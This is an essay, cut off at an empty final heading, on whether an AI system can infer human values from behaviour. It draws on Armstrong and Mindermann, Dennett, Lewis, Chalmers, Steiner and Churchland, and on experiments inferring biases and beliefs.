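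Even a complete description of the brain's algorithm would not, on its own, show which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in any situation, which is its policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm inside, with its parts and the connections between them. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Complete knowledge at one level does not settle the next, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm.

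White-box knowledge can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and be judging her chances by his confidence, which suggests that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could read the program in Alice's head might find a line that estimates her chances from the cards, or one that estimates them from Bob's manner. This would settle the question, provided that the variable called "cards" really stood for the cards, but brain cells don't come with names as a program's variables do.

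Armstrong's essay gives an even simpler case, in which we know an agent's whole algorithm but still can't tell what it values. The agent presses button A over and over. If an outsider presses a third button, the agent switches to pressing button B, and another press switches it back. The agent may value pressing A, in which case the third button is like forced brain surgery. It may value pressing B, in which case the third button frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or it may value whichever button it is currently pressing, in which case the outsider is changing its tastes.

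A complete wiring diagram of the smoker's brain wouldn't answer the question either. It might show a circuit that becomes active at the sight of a lighter and drives his hand towards the packet, but it wouldn't show whether that circuit is his desire for a cigarette or an urge that gets in the way of his desires. That depends on how the circuit is labelled, and a few rules about structure won't settle the labels. If the only rule is that beliefs and preferences must take in information and feed an action selector, someone could swap the two labels. They could also apply "beliefs" and "preferences" to just a pair of wires and call the rest of the brain the action selector, which again describes a man who wants nothing. Richer rules, such as requiring preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, exclude more of these labellings.

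### Folk psychology as the missing assumption

People routinely attribute desires and errors to each other, usually without noticing. Since the theorem holds for human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about someone's values or errors that observing the person cannot supply.

Folk psychology is an obvious source of the assumptions needed to tell desire from error. Most people who heard about the smoker's cigarettes, patches and complaints to friends would say that he wants to stop and can't. They would be relying on rules of thumb, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake and that people usually mean what they say to friends. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests building in assumptions of this kind, including that what people say and what they do should mostly agree. A system with that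 rule would at least detect that something was wrong when the smoker's words and actions conflicted.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong attributes people's agreement about what others want to their evolved empathy. People use empathy both to predict others and to work out their desires, so the two tasks feel like one. A machine that predicts people by other means lacks this link. It could forecast human behaviour perfectly and conclude that everyone is fully rational, and Armstrong thinks this would not be a factual error.

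One reader of the essay objected that preferences are perfectly objective, and that anyone who denied that the reader preferred a happy life to pure agony would be factually wrong. The reader compared preferences to temperature, since some things really are hotter than others even though a temperature scale can run in either direction. This is a good reply to the claim that there is no fact about what the smoker wants, but it is less help to a system that has only the smoker's behaviour, because somebody still has to tell the system which way the scale runs.

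People also agree less about what is desire and what is error than the smoker example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that took its assumptions from folk psychology would have to take them from particular people at a particular time.

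The theorem also doesn't show that the assumptions have to come from folk psychology. Economists have inferred preferences from choices for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and machine-learning researchers both do this by assuming that people maximise expected reward. Even with that assumption, several reward functions fit the same choices, so researchers fix some values by hand. For example, in a study of people who read serial fiction in paid instalments, Lee and colleagues set the value of giving up on a story to zero and measured everything else against it. That is also a normative assumption, although it isn't about what readers believe or intend.

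Simple assumptions can work very well when the goal is not in dispute. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The goal was clear because most travellers want to reach their destination. Smoking is a harder case because whether it serves the smoker's goals is in dispute.

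### Could the labels come cheaply?

Some readers think that Armstrong and Mindermann gave up on simplicity too soon. Programmers shorten long programs by dividing them into reusable parts, and "what this agent wants" may be one of those parts. In an online discussion of Armstrong's work, one commenter gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams change ends at the start of the second period. If a description keeps each team's aim separate from its skills, only one item has to change, whereas a description without that division has to be rewritten from the start. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description need not be the one that separates preferences from everything else, but he agreed that the question was worth testing.

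A more general version of the objection compares explaining people's behaviour to explaining physical events. Physicists use laws and starting conditions, and they could also invent degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting point and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Nobody concludes from this that physicists should stop preferring simple theories. The shortest program for the smoker's behaviour may already contain his desires and weaknesses as separate parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because each would have to include it.

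If this is true, "slightly longer" may be enough to make the reversed pair improbable. In the usual way of converting program length into probability, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, so a reversed pair that needed ten more digits would be about a thousand times less likely. The theorem about arbitrary planners would still stand, but the case against simplicity would be much weaker. Armstrong mainly answers that the sensible pair contains information about which actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to get this information from behaviour. The dispute therefore depends on whether the shortest description of a human being contains something recognisable as desires. Neither side has shown whether it does, but researchers could look for evidence in language models, which learn to predict human writing without any labels.

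Armstrong has described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how many assumptions a system would need. In the optimistic one, the system would need only the assumption that people are at least weakly rational and a few labelled examples, such as a bid influenced by the bidder's social security number, labelled as a bias. It would work out the remaining categories from these. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even a long list of examples would not separate them. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control have little in common, and some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. For example, someone who avoids hiring people of another race may be misjudging the applicants or acting on a preference.

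One suggested way to reduce the assumptions needed is to compare what people do with what they approve of. The smoker lights up every evening but might be glad if a friend hid his cigarettes. If his desires are the same in both cases, the difference must come from errors that affect either his smoking or his approval, but not both. This comparison could provide useful evidence, but it assumes that the desires are the same. People also sometimes approve of things mainly because they sound respectable.

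### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a system could learn people's biases with a little help. They illustrate the harm of assuming the wrong kind of error with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed the delay to impatience rather than a bad time estimate might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

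Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough by itself, because a person who always sought the lowest reward would also be consistent, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true reward function for some tasks, so it could learn the person's errors there and allow for them elsewhere. In the other, they assumed the person was close to rational, and trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before adjusting it to fit the person's behaviour.

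The experiment used simulated agents in place of people. They moved around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, five had a systematic flaw such as impatience, short-sightedness or overconfidence, and another six were the same agents with random noise added. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would earn using the reward function the method had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how often each method correctly predicted an agent's moves on new grids.

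| How the method models the planner | Reward, agents without noise | Reward, agents with noise | Moves predicted, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Network, learns errors from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 62% |
| Network, starts near rational and adjusts | 87% | 86% | 64% |
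| Network, learns everything from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation, assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 26% |

The network that learned everything from scratch was the best at predicting moves, but the reward functions it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation was the worst at predicting moves, partly because an agent often had several equally good ones, but it inferred the most useful reward functions for agents without noise. These results clearly show that predicting what people do and knowing what they want are different skills.

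Learning the agents' errors gave mixed results. Both versions did better on average than a network with a fixed assumption. But for agents without noise, even those with systematic flaws, the exact calculation beat both versions by about nine points, despite wrongly assuming that every agent planned perfectly. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, systems would need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases. The exact sizes of these gaps mean little, because the networks are old and the study involved no real people. The failure of the network that started from scratch is more likely to persist, since better prediction would not have corrected it.

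Later researchers have mostly accepted that assumptions are needed and worked on improving them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds limited attention into its model of the planner, drawing on evidence that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and considers people who are still learning what they like.

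In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that every model of human planning will contain some error, and ask how much error inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. If a mostly accurate planning model always led to a mostly accurate reward function, the inferred values would improve as psychologists improved the model. But if a small mistake about how people plan could produce a large mistake about what they want, the problem might be insurmountable in practice. Skalse and Abate worked out exact conditions under which the standard models go wrong. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong planning model led to large errors in the inferred reward function, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones.

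## Are beliefs and desires in people, or in how we describe them?

Asking how badly a planning model distorts someone's true reward function assumes that they have one. Some philosophers accept this assumption and think that having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about a person's insides that an observer may guess rightly or wrongly. Others compare it to having style, where the answer depends partly on the observer's interests. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that we don't need to choose between these views. He held that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that an observer can detect it only by using a particular strategy of prediction, and can confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy works.

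### Three ways to predict a person

Dennett calls these strategies stances. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer works out what a rational agent in the thing's position ought to believe and want, and predicts that the thing will act accordingly.

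The observer uses simple rules to attribute beliefs and desires to the agent. It assumes the agent believes every truth that matters to the agent's interests and that the agent's experience has made available. If the agent is a person, the observer starts with desires for survival, food, comfort, entertainment and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the person believes is a means to these. The observer needs a special explanation to attribute a false belief or a self-destructive desire. All of these rules are normative assumptions, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved a value learner needs.

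Dennett illustrates the power of the stance with a telephone call. An eavesdropper hears Mrs Gardner say that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and could pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian with unlimited skill in physics could make the same prediction by following every particle, but would have to calculate each turn of the steering wheel and the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. If the Martian had no notion of belief or desire, it could not explain how the eavesdropper succeeded without those calculations.

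Even if the Martian predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors, it would also miss that the market would have reacted in the same way to quite different movements, by him or another broker, that placed the same order. Without knowing this, the Martian wouldn't understand the market, no matter how many closing prices it predicted correctly.

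An observer who takes the intentional stance gives up detail and certainty. The observer can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but may be able to bet confidently that he won't buy utilities today. In chess, the stance usually rules out about nine-tenths of the legal moves without picking one. It also breaks down when people contradict or deceive themselves. Dennett thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants. This is a problem for value learning, because a man who buys nicotine patches in the morning and smokes every evening could easily be such a case, and people like him most need the help.

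### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture is a row of black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine stray dots takes about 90, and the whole message is far shorter than 900 bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

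Dennett moves from patterns of dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by one rule. At each tick, a square with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square goes off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, the squares could form a working computer that plays chess. The grid would need about ten trillion squares, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre each. An observer could predict the computer's next move by updating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out the best chess move and expecting the computer to play it. The second method may fail, since the program may play badly or stray debris on the grid may wreck the computer, but it is the only one a person could carry out. Dennett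 thinks we avoid just as much calculation when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

So beliefs and desires are real to the extent that describing people in terms of them compresses and predicts what they do. This rules out attributions that add nothing. Someone could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew the lectern would stay put. The reading on which the smoker wants to do whatever he does has the same problem, since we could delete the word "wants" without losing anything.

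However, compression does not rule out the perverse reading, on which he hates everything he does, because that reading is barely longer than the sensible one. The rule that people normally want comfort and not pain excludes it. Dennett's test can therefore show that there is a pattern of belief and desire in someone's behaviour, but we need the rules of attribution to determine whether that person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it.

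### Solving for Karl

Two other philosophers tried to say what those rules must be. Donald Davidson set the problem of "radical interpretation" in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out what Karl believes and desires, and what he means by his words. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on.

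Lewis proposed several constraints that the solution should satisfy together. Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires we would expect of someone with his upbringing and experience, which is a version of what philosophers call the principle of charity. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. His words should have meanings that follow from reasonably simple rules and on which he generally speaks truthfully. Davidson relied mainly on charity, arguing that an interpreter can't make sense of someone without supposing that most of what they believe is true.

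The smoker example shows how these constraints work and where they conflict. The readings on which he wants nothing or hates everything he does both fail, because they give him no good reason for anything he does. If he is perfectly content, he has an excellent reason to smoke, but he is lying or confused when he tells his friends that he wishes he could quit. If he is weak-willed, he is telling the truth, but his reasons for smoking are poor. An interpreter has to decide how much irrationality to accept in order to treat him as truthful, and the constraints don't specify how to weigh the two.

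Lewis accepted that some questions about Karl might stay open when no solution fits everything well. But he did not accept that two very different solutions could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he held, this would only show that some constraint was still missing. Davidson, by contrast, thought that several interpretations might work equally well, but that they would differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, as two ways of recording the same facts.

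Dennett thinks that comparing rival accounts of a person's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius makes the problem look too easy, because the two scales never disagree about whether a pond will freeze. Suppose that Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well for many years and treat their failures as noise. Then Brown's account implies that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can dismiss the failed prediction as more noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs.

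Two models of Ella may have equally good records overall, but the difference between them is important for a system meant to help her if one was right about dinners and the other about matters of life and death. The case is invented, though, and in *True Believers* Dennett had called rivals like these "practically negligible" for creatures as complicated as human beings. Nobody has shown that real people can often be interpreted in two such different ways.

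Chalmers revives Lewis's project with AI systems in Karl's place. Engineers can inspect a neural network far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a brain, so the task is now to work out the network's "propositional attitudes", such as believing or wanting that something is the case, from its computations and surroundings. The long-term goal is a "thought log", which for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has a 0.8 chance of achieving it, and the resulting goal of making the move. Theories of what an inner state represents mostly appeal to what the state correlates with and what it causes. Chalmers notes that neither seems to be enough alone, and that theories based on use often don't settle what a state represents.

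We want such a log because the attitude matters as much as the content. A system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may be trying to start one. Chalmers concedes that an account of the algorithm will often predict a system better, but argues that it won't explain why the system acted and will miss generalisations that hold across different algorithms, which is the stockbroker point again. He thinks the everyday terms "belief" and "desire" may be crude, and expects researchers to replace them with "generalised" attitudes so undemanding that a thermostat could have them. But he expects the distinction between how a system takes things to be and how it is trying to make them to survive. The problem is harder for value learning, because it has to interpret a person's mind, whose internal workings are mostly inaccessible.

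### Steiner's argument

If desires are part of one way of describing people, a machine might describe them in another. Charlie Steiner based an argument about value learning on this possibility in *The AI is the model* (2019) and several related essays.

1. A person is a collection of atoms, and no fact about the atoms, taken by itself, is a want. "Charlie wants to go to the gym" belongs to a more abstract description, the kind that people give of each other.
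2. A system trained only to predict will settle on whatever description predicts best, which Steiner calls its "native ontology". This may contain no wants, or things that only partly resemble them.
3. More training of the same sort won't fix this, because the human description was never the most accurate one available.
4. So if we want a system to act on what people want, we have to teach it to model people as people do, using information from people about how they do it.

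Steiner supports the first step with the example of a thermostat, which seems to want the whole house at a set temperature. If someone blocks the upstairs vents, it doesn't try to clear them, and now seems to want only the downstairs warm. We can revise our account of its desires to cover both cases, but each revision makes the account less like a description of an agent, until we are just describing voltages. People are similar. Among our distant ancestors, a person would have seemed to want fresh fruit. If the same person is offered crisps, they seem to want whatever tastes good. If they are given heroin, the best predictions come from chemistry. Steiner thinks that none of these levels of description is the one where the person's true values are found.

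Describing a person in human terms also requires describing their world in human terms. The gym that Charlie wants to visit would still be the same gym with a new floor and different weights, so it is not a particular arrangement of atoms. To represent his desire, a system needs human-like concepts of "going" and "gym" as well as of Charlie. Steiner calls abstraction "contagious" and borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *umwelt* for the world as a creature models it. A tick's umwelt contains little more than things to climb and warm-blooded animals, which it detects by smell and temperature. A value-learning system has to model the umwelt of the person it serves. The experiments with mazes and food trucks avoided this difficulty because the researchers had divided the world into goals, walls and lunches before the inference began.

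Engineers may therefore be unable to extract a person's values separately and give them to a planner. A utility function that covered every possible history of the world, down to the atoms, would be too large to write down or use. The planner would instead have to keep using the human-like model to determine what counts as a gym, for example, so the values would end up spread through the whole system.

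Steiner once assumed that there was a correct model of humans, and that a system with that model would learn values automatically if engineers trained it to predict people. He came to doubt this. He suspects that a model flexible enough to capture human values is also flexible enough to predict people in a way that no human would recognise. He has not proved this, and his argument depends on it.

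### Would a good predictor find the same pattern?

A defender of Dennett could challenge that step. If beliefs and desires compress human behaviour, an efficient predictor should discover them, because it can't follow the particles any more than we can. One reader of Steiner's essays pointed out that we can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move, a prediction that is hard to make without the idea that the champion is trying to win. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (2025) offers a related account of how people came by their own categories, arguing that human learning can be understood as extracting real patterns from sensory data. If that is right, another learner with similar data might arrive at similar categories.

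"Somewhere similar" may not be close enough. Ella's two interpreters both found real patterns, and Dennett himself says that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we can't. The pressure towards our categories also comes from a shortage of time and memory, and a system with more of both can use a longer description with fewer errors. The objection seems to me to show that Steiner's second step is too strong as a general claim, but it only gives us reason to expect that a predictor will represent something like wanting. A system could learn how people use the word "want", and so predict what they say about each other, while using other variables to predict what they do.

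A second difficulty, with the fourth step, is that folk psychology varies between cultures and periods, so it isn't obvious whose version a machine should copy. A priest might have said that the smoker was giving in to temptation and needed resolve, while a doctor might say that he is dependent on nicotine and needs patches. Steiner uses this variety as evidence for his own view, because people didn't all settle on one psychology even though their brains have the same need for efficiency. But it also means that an engineer couldn't follow the instruction to model people "as people do" without first choosing a version.

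Using the vocabulary of the person being helped is a natural solution, and probably the right default. But people can be wrong about themselves even in the terms they like best, and a system that serves a family or a city will have to handle several vocabularies at once. Dennett allows that two cultures might attribute different beliefs to the same person, but adds that how well each attribution predicts is still an objective question. Comparing predictions would help to rule out bad psychologies, but it wouldn't settle whether to use the priest's description or the doctor's if both could predict when the man will next smoke.

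Rohin Shah raised a third problem, about AI systems rather than people, in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). If calling a system an agent means only that the intentional stance has predicted it well so far, Shah asked, why expect the stance to keep working in situations nobody has observed, such as those in which the system could cause human extinction? jbkjr answered that we can demand a model that also works in new situations, but agreed that building one would require further assumptions about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Shah accepted this.

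The point also applies to models of humans, as the crisps and heroin examples show. A system that attributes a love of fruit to someone will go wrong when the shops change, and a powerful AI system would change much more of that person's environment. Steiner asks whether you would trust a system that models your beliefs and desires to design a completely new environment that it predicts you will love. Most people would want to see the environment first. They would be somewhat reassured to know that the model had predicted them well in their old surroundings, and much more reassured if they knew why it had. The objection applies equally to black-box predictors, which also learn from the circumstances people have been in so far.

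### People who live up to their descriptions

The discussion so far has treated people as unaffected by how others describe them. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki defend a different view, often called the regulative view, on which folk psychology is a set of standards as well as a method of prediction. Children learn to say what they think and want, and also learn that others will hold them to it. Someone who says she is a vegetarian and then orders the lamb will have to explain herself. She can apologise, call it a lapse or say she has changed her mind, but she can't dismiss it as a surprising fact about her behaviour. Because people want others to trust and understand them, they mostly act as their stated beliefs and desires would lead others to expect, which is partly why folk psychology predicts well.

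Dennett noticed that putting a desire into words can make it more precise. We often have to say what we want in order to get it, and words are more exact than appetites. A diner who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half-bottle of chilled white Burgundy may have sat down with nothing so specific in mind. Once he has ordered, he has an interest in getting exactly that.

If the regulative view is right, there is another reason to expect the efficient predictor to find beliefs and desires, since people work to keep the pattern clear. The choice of words also matters more. A system that tells the woman who buys lottery tickets that she is a gambler, or that she is a loyal member of the office syndicate, may help make her one. Her later behavior could then look like evidence that the description had been right from the start. A system that predicted her behavior without telling her would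 avoid this, but she would have no chance to object to its account of her or to try to live up to a better one.

The view works best for conduct that people can control and that others see. It explains less about habits, moods and slips. The smoker, for example, is still smoking even though he has told all his friends that he is giving up and they have held him to it.

### One model, several uses

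In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith (2005) suggests that philosophers have argued for so long about what claims folk psychology contains because it contains none. He compares it to scientific models, such as the simplified populations that biologists use to study natural selection. A biologist can work out how an imaginary population would evolve without saying which real population it resembles, or in what respects. One scientist may use the model only to make predictions, while another may take it to describe the real mechanism. Godfrey-Smith calls these different "construals" of the same model.

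On this view, folk psychology is a kit for building imaginary minds out of beliefs, hopes, fears and plans, and people use it for different purposes. A driver who wonders whether the one ahead wants to turn left needs only a prediction, and doesn't care what is going on in the other driver's head. A court that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot is trying to find out what actually moved him. People also switch between these uses in mid-conversation, usually without noticing, as they go from asking what someone will do to asking why.

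This partly answers whether beliefs and desires are in people or in our descriptions. We supply the concepts of belief and desire, but how closely a person fits them is a fact about that person, and may vary from one part of their life to another. A value-learning system might therefore need more than one construal. To guess which shelf a shopper will walk to, it can reason like the driver. To decide that a purchase was a mistake the shopper would be glad to have reversed, it has to make something closer to a court's judgement, which needs better evidence. Labelling parts of a piece of software "belief" and "desire" doesn't settle how seriously to take those labels. Godfrey-Smith thinks that many everyday attributions have no definite conditions under which they would be true. People can live with that vagueness because they sharpen a claim when someone challenges it, but a machine that acts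 on its attributions at once may give nobody the chance to challenge them.

### Measuring a belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a claim about real patterns. They asked whether a single hidden number, read as a degree of belief, could account for what a language model does across many different questions. They used nine language models rather than people, which made it easy to ask the same question many times.

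The researchers used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment will give the higher result. They took 500 cases of each kind and gave the language model 16 separate prompts about each case. In three of the prompts, they asked how likely the event was, in different formats. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability is above one third. The same threshold applies to an action when missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

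If z is the hidden degree of belief, the chance that the language model says yes to a given decision is

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β above zero,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The numbers α and β are fixed for each prompt, and only z changes from case to case. Suppose that β is 3 and that the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is one third. It will then say yes about 11% of the time when z is 0.2, and about 89% of the time when z is 0.5. The restriction on β is important, because without some such limit a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and calling it a belief would be as empty as attributing one to the lectern.

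Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate for kinds of case and wordings of the decision that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. This is modest evidence on Shah's worry about unfamiliar situations, since rewording a decision is a much smaller change than moving to an unfamiliar world.

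The results were less clear about whose belief it was, since it belonged partly to the model and partly to the particular conversation. When two of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, about half the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to start with.

Smolin and Wilder have shown that Dennett's criterion can be turned into a measurement that a system could fail, as the weaker models largely did. They don't claim to have shown that language models really have beliefs, and someone who thinks that beliefs must be inner states of a certain kind could accept all their results. Researchers could put the same 16 questions to doctors. The main limitation for value learning is that the prompts spelled out the stakes of most decisions. The experimenters therefore knew roughly what the model was supposed to want and had to find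 only its belief, whereas with a person both are unknown.

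## What if the mind is not organised into beliefs and desires?

If beliefs and desires are real patterns, they are real because they help us predict people. Eliminativists think they help much less than we suppose, and that a better theory of the brain will replace them instead of explaining them. Chemists once believed that burning wood gave off a substance called phlogiston. When Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston had never existed, not that it was oxygen under another name. If desires are like phlogiston, a system that estimates how much the lottery-ticket buyer wants to win is estimating something that doesn't exist.

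### Churchland's case and the replies

Churchland (1981) argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that folk psychology is a theory with its own laws. One law is that anyone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true. Another is that people who want something, and believe they can get it by acting in a certain way, will act that way unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan. We hardly notice that we are using a theory, just as people in the ancient world thought they could simply see the sky turning around the earth. Introspection is no more reliable, because we describe what we find in the theory's own terms.

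Churchland argues that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It is especially poor at explaining learning, because it treats learning as storing and handling beliefs, which infants must first learn how to do.

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that nobody should expect a theory of why people act to explain sleep and eyesight as well. Critics once held optics back by demanding that theories of light explain the physiology of the eye. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have built good theories out of states much like belief and desire, and they give cognitive dissonance theory as an important example. That example now looks weaker. The theory predicts that people who freely agree to argue against their own opinion will change it more than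 people who had no choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) found no such difference in a replication with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories.

The reply works for sleep and ball games, but less well for mental illness and learning, which change what people do and want. A belief–desire model can record that a man with severe depression no longer seems to want anything, but not whether his old desires have gone or just no longer lead him to act. A system meant to help him would need that information. Peter Carruthers argues in *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that the belief–desire model also poorly explains habits, fast skilled performance and many emotional reactions. The smoker's evening cigarette may be such a habit, in which case even a perfect estimate of his desires would not explain it.

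Churchland also thinks that folk psychology has made no progress. The ancient Greeks explained each other in much the same terms as we do, and we are hardly better at it than Sophocles was. He adds that the theory now explains less than it used to, since people once believed literally in the anger of the wind and the jealousy of the moon. Horgan and Woodward answer that it has changed. They say modern Europeans appeal more to unconscious motives, and more to a person's situation than to fixed character, and they suggest comparing Jane Austen with John Barth to see the difference. They also point out that we judge that a camel died for lack of water much as our ancestors did a thousand years ago, and nobody thinks such judgements are false because they have hardly changed. The exchange settles little, because a theory would change slowly whether it was roughly right about a limited subject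 or simply stuck.

Churchland's most serious charge is that folk psychology fits badly with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together explain how human beings came about and how they work, and beliefs and desires have no place in that explanation. Horgan and Woodward agree that neuroscience will probably never provide neat translations of "belief" and "desire", but deny that this makes them unreal. They point to Davidson's view that every mental event is also a brain event, even though no laws match kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. The ticket buyer's desire for money this Friday would then be a brain event that helps to cause the purchase, even if next Friday's desire is a very different brain event. This is a good answer to the argument that folk psychology is probably false simply because its terms have no neat translation, but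 it doesn't show that her desire exists.

Churchland also anticipated the defence that "belief" and "desire" describe the roles that inner states play, whatever those states are made of. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Faced with atomic chemistry, an alchemist could have kept the theory by redefining "ensouled by mercury" as being in whatever state makes a thing shine and melt. Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, agree that folk psychology is purely a theory about roles, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that this makes the evidence that people fit the theory unusually strong, like the evidence that the Taj Mahal doesn't fit it. The alchemy example shows that anyone can defend any theory in this way, so the defence is only as good as the theory's record. Churchland attributes the alchemists' successes mostly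 to craft knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and the same could be true of people who are good at reading others.

Some philosophers think that eliminativism refutes itself. They argue that stating it expresses a belief, so if there are no beliefs, the statement is meaningless. Churchland compares this to an argument that a seventeenth-century critic might have made against someone who denied that living things contain a vital spirit. The critic would say that a speaker without vital spirit would be dead, so the denial is meaningless. This assumes the theory in dispute, and so does insisting that only beliefs can give words meaning.

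This reply succeeds, but the eliminativist still needs another account of what people do when they assert something. The need is more pressing in value learning, because a system can't serve whatever will replace wants until somebody says what that is. Churchland offers only speculations. In one, thoughts are "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and a spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of a solid, like a shadow on a wall. What a person says she wants would then convey only a small part of the information about her real state.

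Jerry Fodor wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species" (quoted in Stich 2011, *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*). Yet he conceded that a lot of what common sense says about beliefs and desires must be false. For commonsense psychology to survive, he required only that psychology find states that are about something, that cause things, and that the generalisations of common sense are largely true of.

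By this standard, survival is a matter of degree. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody says that they did not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon use this example in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) and conclude that there is no general rule for deciding when a new theory shows that the things an old theory described do not exist and when it only corrects the description. Lycan remarks that nobody accepts eliminativism about beliefs and desires without qualification, and that its defenders present it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

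### Whose mind is the measure?

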